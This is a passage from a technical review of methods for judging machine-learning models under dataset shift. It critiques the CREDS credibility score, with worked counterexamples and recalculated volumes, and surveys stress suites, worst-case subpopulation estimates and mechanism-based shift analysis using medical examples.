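| MNIST | 0.971 | 0.853 | 0.745 | 0.646 | 0.550 |
| SVHN | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.847 | 0.730 | 0.617 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.881 | 0.774 | 0.667 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.884 | 0.776 | 0.667 |
| STL-10 | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.660 |

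The scores for the three collections of animals and vehicles never differ by more than 0.007. For scale, the formula gives a score of 0.667 when every mean stays the same and every spread grows to about 1.7 times its training value.

MNIST has the largest drop, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to its simpler learned features being more susceptible to noise. The formula may be part of the reason. It measures change in units of the training spread, and large parts of an MNIST image, such as the black margins, hardly vary. If some of the 49 features also hardly vary, even weak noise shifts them by many standard deviations. A feature that is constant within a class would have a training spread of zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and the paper does not explain how to handle that case.

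### Whether CREDS tracks accuracy

Bansal and colleagues write that CREDS gives estimates comparable to accuracy and conclude that the two are strongly correlated. Their evidence is a single figure in which both fall as the noise rises from 0 to 50%. They report no correlation coefficient. They give no accuracies for the pairs of datasets, so a reader can't tell whether the score of 0.892 from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 goes with an accuracy loss of 2 points or 30.

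CREDS and accuracy both get worse with noise, so they will always look related. The percentage of noise would also rank the noisy test sets perfectly, as long as accuracy falls at every step. A more informative test would check whether similar scores go with similar accuracy when the shifts have different causes. The CIFAR-10 model has a CREDS of 0.892 on STL-10 and 0.881 on CIFAR-10 images with 20% noise. If CREDS tracked accuracy across kinds of shift, the model should be about equally accurate on both. The figure covers only noise, so it doesn't test this.

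The paper does not compare CREDS with other methods, such as average confidence, or compare different models on the same shift. CREDS would probably compare models poorly, because the model enters the formula only through its feature importances. If a forest separates two classes with 95% accuracy and we reverse all its answers, the reversed forest still splits on the same features in the same places. Its importances and CREDS are therefore identical, but its accuracy is 5%. On data that resemble the training data, CREDS is close to 1 for any model, good or bad. The caution in the paper that CREDS is not a performance score fits the formula better than the paper's claim about accuracy does.

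*Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025) also uses KL divergence this way, but more cautiously. It compares the divergence between datasets of electron-microscope images with a network's loss on unfamiliar data. It cautions that the divergence is not a calibrated distance, and that estimating or bounding the loss would likely require a more precise measure.

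### Where the labels of the new data come from

CREDS compares each class in the new data with the same class in the training data, so someone has to sort the new data into classes. This is easy for benchmark collections, which come with labels, although their classes don't always match. CIFAR-10 has a class of frogs where STL-10 has monkeys, and Bansal and colleagues do not explain how they matched them. Sorting the data is a serious obstacle for the second hospital. If the hospital supplies diagnoses, an evaluator can run the network on the labelled images and count its errors, which answers her question more directly than any credibility score. If it supplies only 100 labelled images, perhaps one of them shows pneumonia, and she can't compute a standard deviation from one image.

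When labels are available, CREDS is more useful for diagnosis. The credibility of each feature in each class shows where the data have changed. An evaluator who already knows that the network does badly at the second hospital might find that pneumonia images there are much darker, while the other images look the same as before.

Without labels, she could sort the new images by the network's own predictions, but its mistakes would then carry over into the score. Consider a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two equally common classes, A centred at −1 and B at +1. A model that answers A below 0 and B above it is right 84% of the time. Now suppose that the classes trade places in deployment, so that the model is right only 16% of the time:

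| | Nothing changes | Classes trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 16% |
| CREDS with correct labels | 1 | 0.135 |
| CREDS with the model's predictions as labels | 0.944 | 0.944 |

With correct labels, each class has moved by two standard deviations, and the score drops sharply. Without labels, the two cases look identical, so they must get the same score. Comparing all the new inputs with all the training inputs, regardless of class, doesn't help either, because CREDS would then be 1 in both cases.

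### High credibility with low accuracy

Even with correct labels, CREDS can miss a complete failure. Suppose that an input consists of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the label is their XOR, meaning 1 if the features differ and 0 if they are the same. A model learns this rule perfectly. In deployment the rule flips, and the label is now 1 if the features are the same:

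| | Inputs in class 0 | Inputs in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Deployment | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

Within each class, each feature is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time. No mean or spread has changed, so every credibility is 1 and CREDS is 1, whatever the importances, but the accuracy is 0%. The assumption of normal distributions doesn't cause this mismatch, since each feature's exact distribution within each class is also unchanged.

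A change in how features vary together is more common than a complete reversal of the rule. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with each feature having a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In one version the two features vary independently within a class, and in another they rise and fall almost exactly together. The paper uses these versions to show when a second feature adds information, but they can also serve as training and deployment data. A model that adds the two features and checks whether the sum is positive is right 92% of the time in the independent version, but only 84% of the time in the correlated version, where the second feature adds almost no information. CREDS is 1.000 to three decimal places.

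*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) calls this a correlation shift and defines it as a change in the joint distribution that leaves each feature's own distribution within a small tolerance. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider an attacker who causes such a shift by taking control of one sensor in a network and replaying its readings from the day before. The replayed readings have the right distribution on their own but no longer agree with those of nearby sensors. Kulinski and colleagues therefore test each feature's distribution given the values of all the others. These conditional distributions are harder to estimate because few past examples match on all the other features. A version of the test based on the nearest examples was slow and performed relatively poorly, so they prefer to fit one statistical model to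 all the features jointly.

A less demanding remedy would be to replace the separate standard deviations with a covariance matrix, which also records how each pair of features varies together. Zhang and colleagues give the KL formula for this case. The change would catch both examples above, but for 49 features it requires estimating 1,225 numbers per class instead of 49, which is a lot for a small dataset. It can still fail when the label depends on whether the number of 1s among three features is odd. Any two of those features are then independent within each class, and flipping the rule changes neither the means nor the covariances.

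Mougan and colleagues compare explanations instead of inputs. For each prediction they compute Shapley values, which divide the prediction into a contribution from each feature, and then test whether the distribution of these contributions has changed. In one experiment they used two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2, and a model that had learned to predict roughly their product. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, tests on the separate features detected no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the Shapley values did (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The experiment doesn't show how much the shift affected the model's accuracy. The method also wouldn't detect the XOR reversal without new labels, because the Shapley values are the same if the model and the inputs are. When Mougan and colleagues study a change in the labelling rule, they train a second model on the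 new labels and compare its explanations with those of the first.

CREDS also stays the same when class shares change, because it weights classes by their shares in training. The classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow became more accurate under label shift, but its CREDS would stay at 1.

### Low credibility with high accuracy

The score can also be very low when the model still works well. Suppose a single feature separates two classes centred at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model places its cutoff at 0. In deployment, both classes move outwards by two standard deviations, to −7 and +7. Each class now has a credibility of exp(−2), so CREDS is 0.135, far below the 0.458 from MNIST to SVHN. The model remains almost 100% accurate, and the classes are easier to separate than before.

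The formula squares the difference between the means, so the score doesn't depend on the direction of the move. This matters more when the classes start close together. With centres at −1 and +1, the model is 84% accurate. Moving each class outward by two standard deviations puts the centres at −3 and +3 and raises the accuracy to 99.9%. Moving each inward by the same amount swaps the centres and lowers the accuracy to 16%. CREDS is 0.135 in both cases. To distinguish them, an evaluator would need to know where the model's cutoff lies, which feature importances do not show.

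### In what sense the score is "dataset-independent"

Bansal and colleagues call CREDS a "dataset-independent" metric, which is accurate only in a narrow sense. The score does depend on the data, since the same MNIST model has a CREDS of 0.971 on MNIST and 0.458 on SVHN. But the formula has no constants to tune for a particular dataset, and its result always lies between 0 and 1. It also requires only means and standard deviations from the new data, so an evaluator without deployment data can use hypothetical values, as in credibility curves and the volume under the surface (VUS).

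A CREDS of 0.8 on chest X-rays may go with a very different loss of accuracy than a CREDS of 0.8 on street photographs. The score also depends on which features are used to describe the data. Changing a feature's units makes no difference, because the formula divides by the training spread, but combining features does. In the example from Guyon and Elisseeff, CREDS was 1.000 while accuracy fell from 92% to 84%. If the developer had given the model the sum and difference of the two features instead, the model could make the same predictions using the sum alone. The spread of the sum within each class grows by a factor of 1.41 between the two versions, so CREDS would be 0.858. Bansal and colleagues do not say how they reduced their images to 49 or 64 features, so we cannot tell how much their scores depend on that choice.

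## Profiling a model with no deployment data: credibility curves, heat maps and volume under the surface

An evaluator with no images from the second hospital can assume values for the means and standard deviations that CREDS needs, then vary them to see how the score changes. Bansal and colleagues profile models this way with two credibility curves, a heat map, and a volume that summarizes the heat map in one number.

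### Two curves and a heat map

Each curve holds either the means or the spreads of the features at the values measured on a test collection and varies the other. The heat map varies both, so it is the only one of the three that needs no new data.

| Profile | Mean of every feature | Spread of every feature | Summary | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean curve | One common value μ, from −5 to 5 | As in the test collection | Area | 10 |
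| Spread curve | As in the test collection | One common value σ, from 0 to 5 | Area | 5 |
| Heat map | One common value μ, from −5 to 5 | One common value σ, from 0 to 5 | Volume (VUS) | 50 |

The height of a curve, or the colour of the heat map, is the credibility of a class at that mean and spread. The summaries average over the classes with the same weights as CREDS. If C(μ, σ) is the resulting average credibility, the volume is

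VUS = ∫₀⁵ ∫₋₅⁵ C(μ, σ) dμ dσ.

Dividing it by 50 gives the average credibility over the whole grid. Bansal and colleagues abbreviate "area under the curve" to AUC, but these areas are unrelated to the AUC that measures how well a classifier ranks cases.

For a single feature with a training mean of 0 and a training spread of 1, the mean curve is a bell that peaks at μ = 0 and has an area of 2.51. The spread curve starts at 0, peaks at σ = 1 and drops to 0.055 at σ = 3, with an area of 1.65. A wide peak means the score falls slowly as the data change. On the heat map, the peak marks the mean and spread at which the class looks most like its training data. Bansal and colleagues use the maps to compare classes within a model.

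They also report the highest point of each curve as the maximum credibility a model can reach. For the MNIST model on SVHN images, the plain score is 0.458 and the mean curve peaks at 0.632, and they interpret the gap as unused potential. But the peak can be lower than the plain score. On MNIST test images, the same model has a plain score of 0.971, while its mean curve peaks at 0.756 and its spread curve at 0.869.

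This happens because the curves force every feature to the same value. Suppose two equally important features have training means of −1 and +1 and a spread of 1. Test data that match the training data score 1. On the mean curve, both features must share a mean, so the highest possible score is 0.607, at a mean of 0. The curve's maximum therefore covers only hypothetical datasets, which may not include the real one.

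### The published volumes

Bansal and colleagues report a VUS of 13.93 for the SVHN model, 13.64 for CINIC-10, 13.55 for CIFAR-10, 13.39 for STL-10 and 10.99 for MNIST. They conclude that SVHN models generalise better than MNIST models, and that the CINIC-10 model does slightly better than the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 models because its training set is larger and more varied. The second conclusion is weakly supported, because the three models' scores span only 0.25 and each has a standard deviation across runs of at least 0.50.

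The gap between SVHN and MNIST is larger, but we should know what volume to expect before interpreting it. We calculated the comparison figures below from the published formula by numerical integration, and they do not come from the paper.

If every feature has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 within each class, the formula as printed gives a VUS of 4.1, less than half of any of the five published values. KL divergence depends on direction, and swapping the training data and the new data gives 14.0, which is close to four of the five. The same swap raises the area under the spread curve from 1.65 to 2.77, and the paper reports 2.75 for the SVHN model on its own test images.

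Features with a larger spread would also raise the volume, so these matches alone don't settle the matter. The two areas together come closer to doing so. On a model's own test images the spread hardly changes, which makes the mean-curve area the same in both directions, namely 2.51 times the average spread of the features within a class. For the CIFAR-10 model the area is 2.387, so the average spread is about 0.95. With that one number we can calculate the other two quantities in the reversed direction and compare them with the published ones:

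| Trained on | Average spread | Spread-curve area, calculated | Reported | VUS, calculated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 2.43 | 2.314 | 11.4 | 10.99 |
| SVHN | 1.08 | 2.85 | 2.750 | 14.8 | 13.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 2.71 | 2.705 | 13.5 | 13.55 |
| STL-10 | 0.94 | 2.69 | 2.686 | 13.4 | 13.39 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.97 | 2.73 | 2.718 | 13.7 | 13.64 |

The calculation crudely assumes that all of a model's features have the same spread and a mean of 0, but it still puts the five models in the published order. The printed formula fits the published results badly, because it makes the area under the spread curve about 0.66 times the area under the mean curve, whatever the spread of the features, while the published ratios range from 1.02 to 1.23.

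The experiments therefore very probably used the reversed divergence. The inverted ratio in the paper's general definition of credibility suggests the same slip. The direction matters when credibility is used as a warning, because the printed version gives low scores to new data that stray outside the training range, while the reversed version gives low scores to data that fail to cover that range and much milder penalties to data that are spread far too widely. If a feature's mean stays the same and its spread grows to five times the training value, its credibility is 0.00003 as printed and 0.32 reversed. Much of the published volume comes from the region where the new data are spread too widely.

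### What the volume measures

In either direction, the VUS depends mostly on the scale of the features. A decision tree only compares features with cutoffs, so doubling every feature and retraining produces a forest with the same predictions and the same CREDS. But the grid still runs from −5 to 5 and from 0 to 5, so the VUS changes. For features that start with a spread of 1, doubling them raises the reversed VUS from 14.0 to 20.5, and halving them lowers it to about 8.1.

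Varying the mean and spread in units of each feature's own training values would remove the effect of scale, but it would also give every feature the same heat map. Because the importances sum to 1, the weighted average would be that same heat map, and every model would get the same VUS.

Scaling each feature to an overall mean of 0 and spread of 1, which is common practice, can give a useful feature a lower reversed VUS than a useless one. This happens because, after scaling, a feature that differs more between classes varies less within each class. Suppose a useless feature has both classes centred at 0, with a spread of 1 in each. Its reversed VUS is 14.0, and a model that relies on it is right half the time. Another feature has its classes centred at −0.71 and +0.71 with a spread of 0.71 in each, which also gives an overall spread of about 1. A model that relies on this feature is right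 84% of the time, but the reversed VUS is only 10.8.

This may fully explain the SVHN and MNIST results. MNIST's handwritten digits on a black background differ in where the ink is, so a feature that records brightness in one region varies less among images of the same digit than across digits. SVHN's house numbers vary in colour and lighting, and the average images of different digits look much alike. The paper doesn't report how the features were scaled, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain MNIST's low average spread without assuming that MNIST models generalise worse.

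### Does noise do its harm through the mean or the spread?

When Bansal and colleagues add noise to the test images, the peak of the mean curve barely moves, while the peak of the spread curve drops. For the CIFAR-10 model, raising the noise from zero to 40% lowers the mean curve's peak from 0.976 to 0.964 and the spread curve's peak from 0.995 to 0.700. The other four models show the same pattern. They conclude that noise limits robustness mainly by changing the variance.

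The definitions imply the opposite. The mean curve keeps the noisy spread and replaces the noisy means with the best common value. Its peak stays high, so the noisy spread does little damage. The spread curve keeps the noisy means and replaces the noisy spread. Its peak falls, so the damage must come from the noisy means. The paper seems to have attributed each drop to the quantity that the curve varies, even though the curve replaces that quantity's noisy values.

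The published figures allow a rough estimate of both changes. In the reversed direction, the rise in the mean-curve area shows how much the spread has grown, and the fall in the spread curve's peak shows how far the means have moved. (As printed, the formula could not produce a rise at all: the area is largest when the spread has not changed. For CIFAR-10 it climbs from 2.387 to 2.707.) Putting the two estimates back into the reversed formula gives a CREDS, which we can check against the published one:

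| Noise | Means moved, in training spreads | Spread multiplied by | CREDS, calculated | CREDS, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| 40% | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.665 | 0.667 |

The agreement is close enough to suggest that the ordinary CREDS scores also used the reversed divergence. At 40% noise, the change in spread alone would lower the score to about 0.98, and the change in the means alone would lower it to 0.59.

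The shift in the means is strange because the paper describes the noise as normal with a mean of 0, which should widen a feature's distribution without shifting it. In these figures, the means shift by about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the added noise. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 would give nearly that ratio, since its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.29. Normal noise could also shift the means if the software cut off pixel values below zero. The paper doesn't describe the processing in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

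### What a usable curve would need

The most serious gap in all these profiles is that none of them shows accuracy. An evaluator who wants to know how many mistakes a model will make at a given shift needs a profile with accuracy, or some other measure of error, on the vertical axis.

For the car's pedestrian classifier, such a curve is easy to draw if only the share of night driving changes. Accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% with no night driving to 60% when all driving is at night. A second classifier that is right on 90% of day photographs and 85% of night ones starts lower, but it overtakes the first once more than a sixth of the driving is at night. The two curves can be compared because the share of night driving means the same thing for both models.

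Such a curve also gives exp(−D) a meaning that it lacks in CREDS. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe exp(−D) as a measure of instability, where D is the divergence of the smallest shift that flips the sign of an estimated quantity. A variant uses the smallest shift that makes a model's prediction error unacceptable. If the car's maker cannot accept an accuracy of 77.5% or less, the first classifier fails when half the driving is at night. The divergence of that shift is 0.51, so the measure is exp(−0.51) = 0.60. A higher value would mean a more fragile model. No change in the share of night driving makes the second classifier fail. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) extends the idea to shifts that corrupt the data as well as reweight them.

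The shifts also have to be ones that could happen. The heat map gives every feature the same mean and spread, which no change of hospital or weather would do. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, instead start from the process that produces the data and change one part of it. In their running example, a model diagnoses a disease from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, its result. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. They ask what would happen if another hospital tested more or fewer people.

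From the set-up that Thams and colleagues give, we can work out the accuracy of the best model for the original hospital as testing changes for everyone:

| Change in the log-odds of testing | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 69.2% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 74.8% |
| +0.5 | 38% | 82% | 75.1% |
| +1 | 50% | 88% | 73.8% |
| +2 | 73% | 95% | 69.2% |

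The model performs better with slightly more testing but worse with much more, and a smaller change is enough to harm it when testing decreases. Thams and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the model's loss, a measure of error that also takes its predicted probabilities into account. A divergence from the training data is by definition lowest when nothing changes, so it could not show that slightly more testing improves performance.

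They estimate these curves from labelled source data alone. One way is importance weighting, with weights computed from the hypothetical shift instead of from deployment data. This method quickly becomes useless as the shift grows. If a normally distributed feature moves by δ standard deviations, the effective sample size shrinks to exp(−δ²) of the original, so 1,000 labelled examples count as 368 at one standard deviation, 18 at two, and less than one at three. With features scaled to a spread of 1, the VUS includes shifts of up to five, and for most of these the source data contain practically no evidence about accuracy.

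Thams and colleagues prefer an approximation for small shifts. It starts with the loss on the source data, then adds the slope times the size of the shift and half the curvature times the size squared. The slope and curvature come from how errors vary with the feature in the source data. For a shift in the average age of patients, the slope is the covariance of loss and age divided by the standard deviation of age. If a model is wrong on 10% of patients and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with age, the slope is 0.03. A population one standard deviation older would then have an error rate about 3 points higher, before the correction for curvature. For large shifts, the approximation is steadier than weighting but can be biased, because a parabola fits the true curve only near its starting point.

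They tested it on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, which let them create any shift and measure the true accuracy. They used 31 parameters to vary how often attributes such as baldness, glasses or lipstick go with age and gender, then searched for the combination that lowered accuracy most within a size limit. Over 100 repetitions, accuracy averaged 91.2% before the shift and 87.4% after it, and the method predicted 86.3%. In one typical repetition the prediction was 84.4%, three points too low. The shifts were small and involved only recorded attributes. Thams and colleagues point out that the method does not readily extend to changes in the images themselves when the attributes stay the same, as would happen with a new scanner. They also warn that if the evaluator leaves out a shift that matters in practice, even the predicted worst case will be too optimistic.

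*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes generating the missing data. An evaluator trains a generative model on source data, shifts one feature, such as by setting the mean age to 50, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the synthetic examples. Repeating this for each size of shift gives an accuracy curve even where real examples are scarce, but the generator also had the least training data there. Stress tests on altered images count errors directly, but they also need to be checked against real data. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for chest X-rays, and in one set of comparisons its tests correctly predicted the direction of the real change in 83% of cases.

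Finally, the five published volumes can't show which model is better. They come from five forests, each trained on its own collection with its own features, so any measure would mix the quality of the models with the properties of the data. A fair test would profile several models on the same features and then check whether the profiles predict how the models rank on real shifted data. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) reports a test of this sort for a different score that also uses only source images. The score compares how much a model's outputs vary between pairs of images with the same meaning and between random pairs. Across 27 ImageNet models, its rank correlation with performance on ObjectNet was 0.984. Part of that correlation comes from ordinary test accuracy, because models that do well on one dataset tend to do well on others. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations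 across the shifted collections were still between 0.662 and 0.949, so the score adds a good deal of information beyond test accuracy.

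## Finding the inputs on which a model will fail: stress tests, worst-case groups and applicability maps

The second hospital can't use a score for the whole model to decide which X-rays to leave to its radiologists. An evaluator with labelled source data can look directly for the kinds of input on which the model is likely to fail. She can alter the images and see when accuracy drops, search for the group with the highest loss, map which inputs the training data don't cover, or cluster the errors and look at what they have in common.

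### Stress suites

To build a stress suite, an evaluator alters labelled test images at several strengths without changing the correct label, then plots the model's accuracy against the strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each.

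Averaging the results over all strengths can favour the wrong model. Suppose two X-ray networks have these accuracies as blur increases:

| Network | No blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 89% | 85% | 60% | 40% | 72.8% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 66% | 77.6% |

Network B has the better average. But if half the second hospital's images are sharp, 30% have level 1 blur and 20% have level 2, network A will read 88.7% of them correctly and network B only 84.2%. The suite doesn't include how often each level occurs at the hospital, so the evaluator needs at least a sample of the hospital's images to make this calculation.

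The levels also mean different things for different alterations. Level 3 blur may leave an image easy to read while level 3 noise makes it unrecognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing each model's error by that of an older network, AlexNet. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that a reference model is just another arbitrary yardstick, and they propose human accuracy as the scale. They convert each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and compute

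score = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images.

For example, if people's accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.85. Dividing this change by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of −4.2. Two distortions with the same score are about equally hard for people, whatever their settings.

Xu and colleagues applied this to an existing dataset of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people tested on each. People did significantly better than chance on 54 of them. The hospital would learn little from a model's failure on the other 11, since its radiologists can presumably read its images. Xu and colleagues also compared the errors of people with those of two common model designs, convolutional networks and transformers. They found that one design's errors are closer to people's under mild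 distortions and the other's under severe ones, though their abstract and introduction disagree about which is which. Averaging over strengths would hide this difference. A human scale is less suited to forecasting, because a network may fail on changes that people barely notice, such as a different scanner.

Results on artificially altered images may not carry over well to natural shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. However, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that training on artificially altered images did help with some real shifts. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained give a narrower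 reason for doubt. Their performance differed widely on pixelated photographs but hardly at all on the natural photographs in ObjectNet, so a copy's lead on the former could not have produced a similar lead on the latter.

A stress suite is therefore good evidence that a model has a particular weakness, but it doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy the model will lose in a new place. If the second hospital's images are darker, the evaluator can darken the Mount Sinai images to match, but she should check the result on a few labelled images from the second hospital.

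### The worst-case group

Instead of altering the images, an evaluator can search the existing test data for the group on which the model does worst. She needs to set a minimum size for the group, because otherwise the answer is always the single worst image. Take ten labelled X-rays and the network's loss on each, where a confident wrong answer gives a high loss:

| Patient and scanner | Losses | Average |
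|---|---|---|
| Older, portable | 1.6, 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Younger, fixed | 1.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Older, fixed | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Younger, portable | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average loss is 0.5. The loss of the worst 20% depends on which attributes may define a group:

| Attributes that define the groups | Average loss of the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.62 |
| Scanner | 0.65 |
| Age and scanner | 1.1 |
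| None: choose any two images | 1.4 |

The problem lies with older patients on portable scanners, and looking at age and scanner separately misses most of it. Allowing any two images to be chosen is too flexible, because the selection then includes the younger patient with a loss of 1.2. That error may have been due to chance, since the network did well on the two similar patients.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, turn this into a method for large datasets, where attributes such as age are continuous and few patients share the same values. The evaluator chooses the attributes and the minimum share α, and then:

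1. sets aside part of the labelled data and trains a second model on the rest to predict the first model's loss from the attributes;
2. picks the share α of the set-aside examples with the highest predicted loss, and averages those predictions;
3. adds the average difference between actual and predicted loss in the picked group;
4. repeats this with each part of the data set aside in turn, and averages the results.

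The third step largely replaces the predictions with observed losses. The evaluator needs to set data aside because a group chosen and measured on the same examples would look worse than it is. Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as it does for an ordinary average, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. Small groups still require a lot of data, since the worst 5% of 1,000 examples is only 50.

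An evaluator who can't settle on a minimum group size can instead set the highest average loss she would accept and find the smallest α that keeps the worst group within that limit. In the example with ten X-rays, a limit of 0.8 gives an α of 40%, because the two older patients on portable scanners and two of the younger ones on fixed scanners have an average loss of exactly 0.8, and any smaller share would allow a worse average. An α this high is a bad sign because it means that even large groups can have unacceptable losses.

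Li, Namkoong and Xia tested whether the score helps to choose a model. They took four networks that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and scored them on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier. Three had learned first from ImageNet, and the fourth from CLIP's much larger collection of 400 million images with captions. They then looked at how the networks did on images from 2016 to 2018:

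| Network | Loss, older images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa | Loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, training for invariance | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

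All four networks had an accuracy of about 60% on the older images. The DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss on them but the lowest accuracy later on. The CLIP-based network had the best worst-case score and turned out best on every later measure. The result is encouraging but covers only four networks and one dataset. The score also seems to have reflected overconfidence more than extra mistakes. On the African images, the CLIP-based network was only 5 points more accurate than the ordinary DenseNet, but its loss was 43% lower. An evaluator who cares mainly about the number of mistakes would do better with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

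A high loss in the worst group may mean that the group's outcomes are hard to predict, rather than that the model is at fault. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable score can differ between patient groups, which makes it hard to define a worst case. Li, Namkoong and Xia may have met this problem with warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They compared four models that predict the dose, using data on 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average, and a simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones. The four models may share a flaw, or the recorded data may not be enough for any model to predict these patients' doses well.

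### Holding the patients fixed

The worst group may also differ from the other patients in characteristics that the evaluator wants to hold fixed. In the example with ten X-rays, the worst 20% are all from older patients, so the group's loss combines the effects of scanner and age. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator choose which variables must keep their distribution and which may change. If half the patients must be older and half younger, the worst 20% consists of one older patient on a portable scanner and one younger patient on a fixed scanner. The loss, calculated from group averages, is then 0.8 instead of 1.1.

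Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had records of 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital and held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They let the rate at which doctors order a laboratory test vary while keeping demographics and disease status fixed. That rate was 11% at this hospital and 23% at a second one with a similar population. As the worst-case group got smaller, the share of its patients who had been tested rose, reaching 23% when the group made up 39% of the sample. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that group and well inside the estimate's 95% interval.

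This is a rare check against a real hospital, but a mild one, because doubling the rate of testing reduced the model's accuracy only slightly and left little drop to predict. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, since only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues got a more practical result from the worst groups. The link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened as the groups got smaller, which suggests that the model will do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. They also ran qSOFA, an established warning score, on the same groups and found it less accurate than the model on all of them. Such a comparison helps separate the model's own weaknesses from cases that are hard for any method.

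Li, Namkoong and Xia dispute the theory behind this estimator. They write that the proof appears to be wrong, because it treats the cutoff between the worst group and everyone else as a separate quantity to estimate. In simple cases, the choice of cutoff has little effect on the result. For a minimum share α and a cutoff η, both methods start from

average of max(predicted loss − η, 0) / α + η.

With the group averages of the ten X-rays and α = 20%, the formula gives 1.1 for every cutoff between 0.5 and 1.1. Because the formula is flat around the correct cutoff, a small error in the cutoff barely changes the result. The dispute may therefore affect the proof more than the computed values.

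Neither method can find a failure on patients who are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

### Shifts in one named mechanism

Thams and colleagues show that even a minimum share of 20% can allow an absurd shift, such as one in which only healthy patients are tested, which happens at no hospital. In their example of laboratory testing, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and leave 27% of sick ones untested. If we keep the share of sick patients fixed, the worst 20% can be made up of half healthy patients, all tested, and half sick patients, all untested. From their set-up, we can calculate that the model's accuracy drops from 74.8% to about 15%.

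They therefore describe the shift as a change in one mechanism, such as the log-odds that a doctor orders the test, and limit its size. Suppose the log-odds can change by at most 1 for sick patients and for healthy ones. If they rise by 1 for healthy patients and fall by 1 for sick ones, doctors test half of each group. Whether a patient was tested then gives no information about the disease, and accuracy drops to 56%. This large loss comes from a shift that could happen if a hospital tested patients at random.

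The evaluator has to vary the right mechanism. If doctors consider a patient's age when they order tests, and the evaluator changes the testing rates without accounting for age, the reweighting will also change the age distribution of the patients, which a real change in testing policy would not do.

Searching for the worst shift can also overestimate the harm. In the experiment with synthetic faces, Thams and colleagues compared their approximation for small shifts with a search that used importance weighting. The worst shift found by the weighted search was predicted to lower accuracy from 91.2% to 82.1%, but the true figure was 88.9%. The search had selected from many noisy estimates one that noise had made too low. The approximation found a more harmful shift in 96 of 100 repetitions, and its predictions were closer to the truth.

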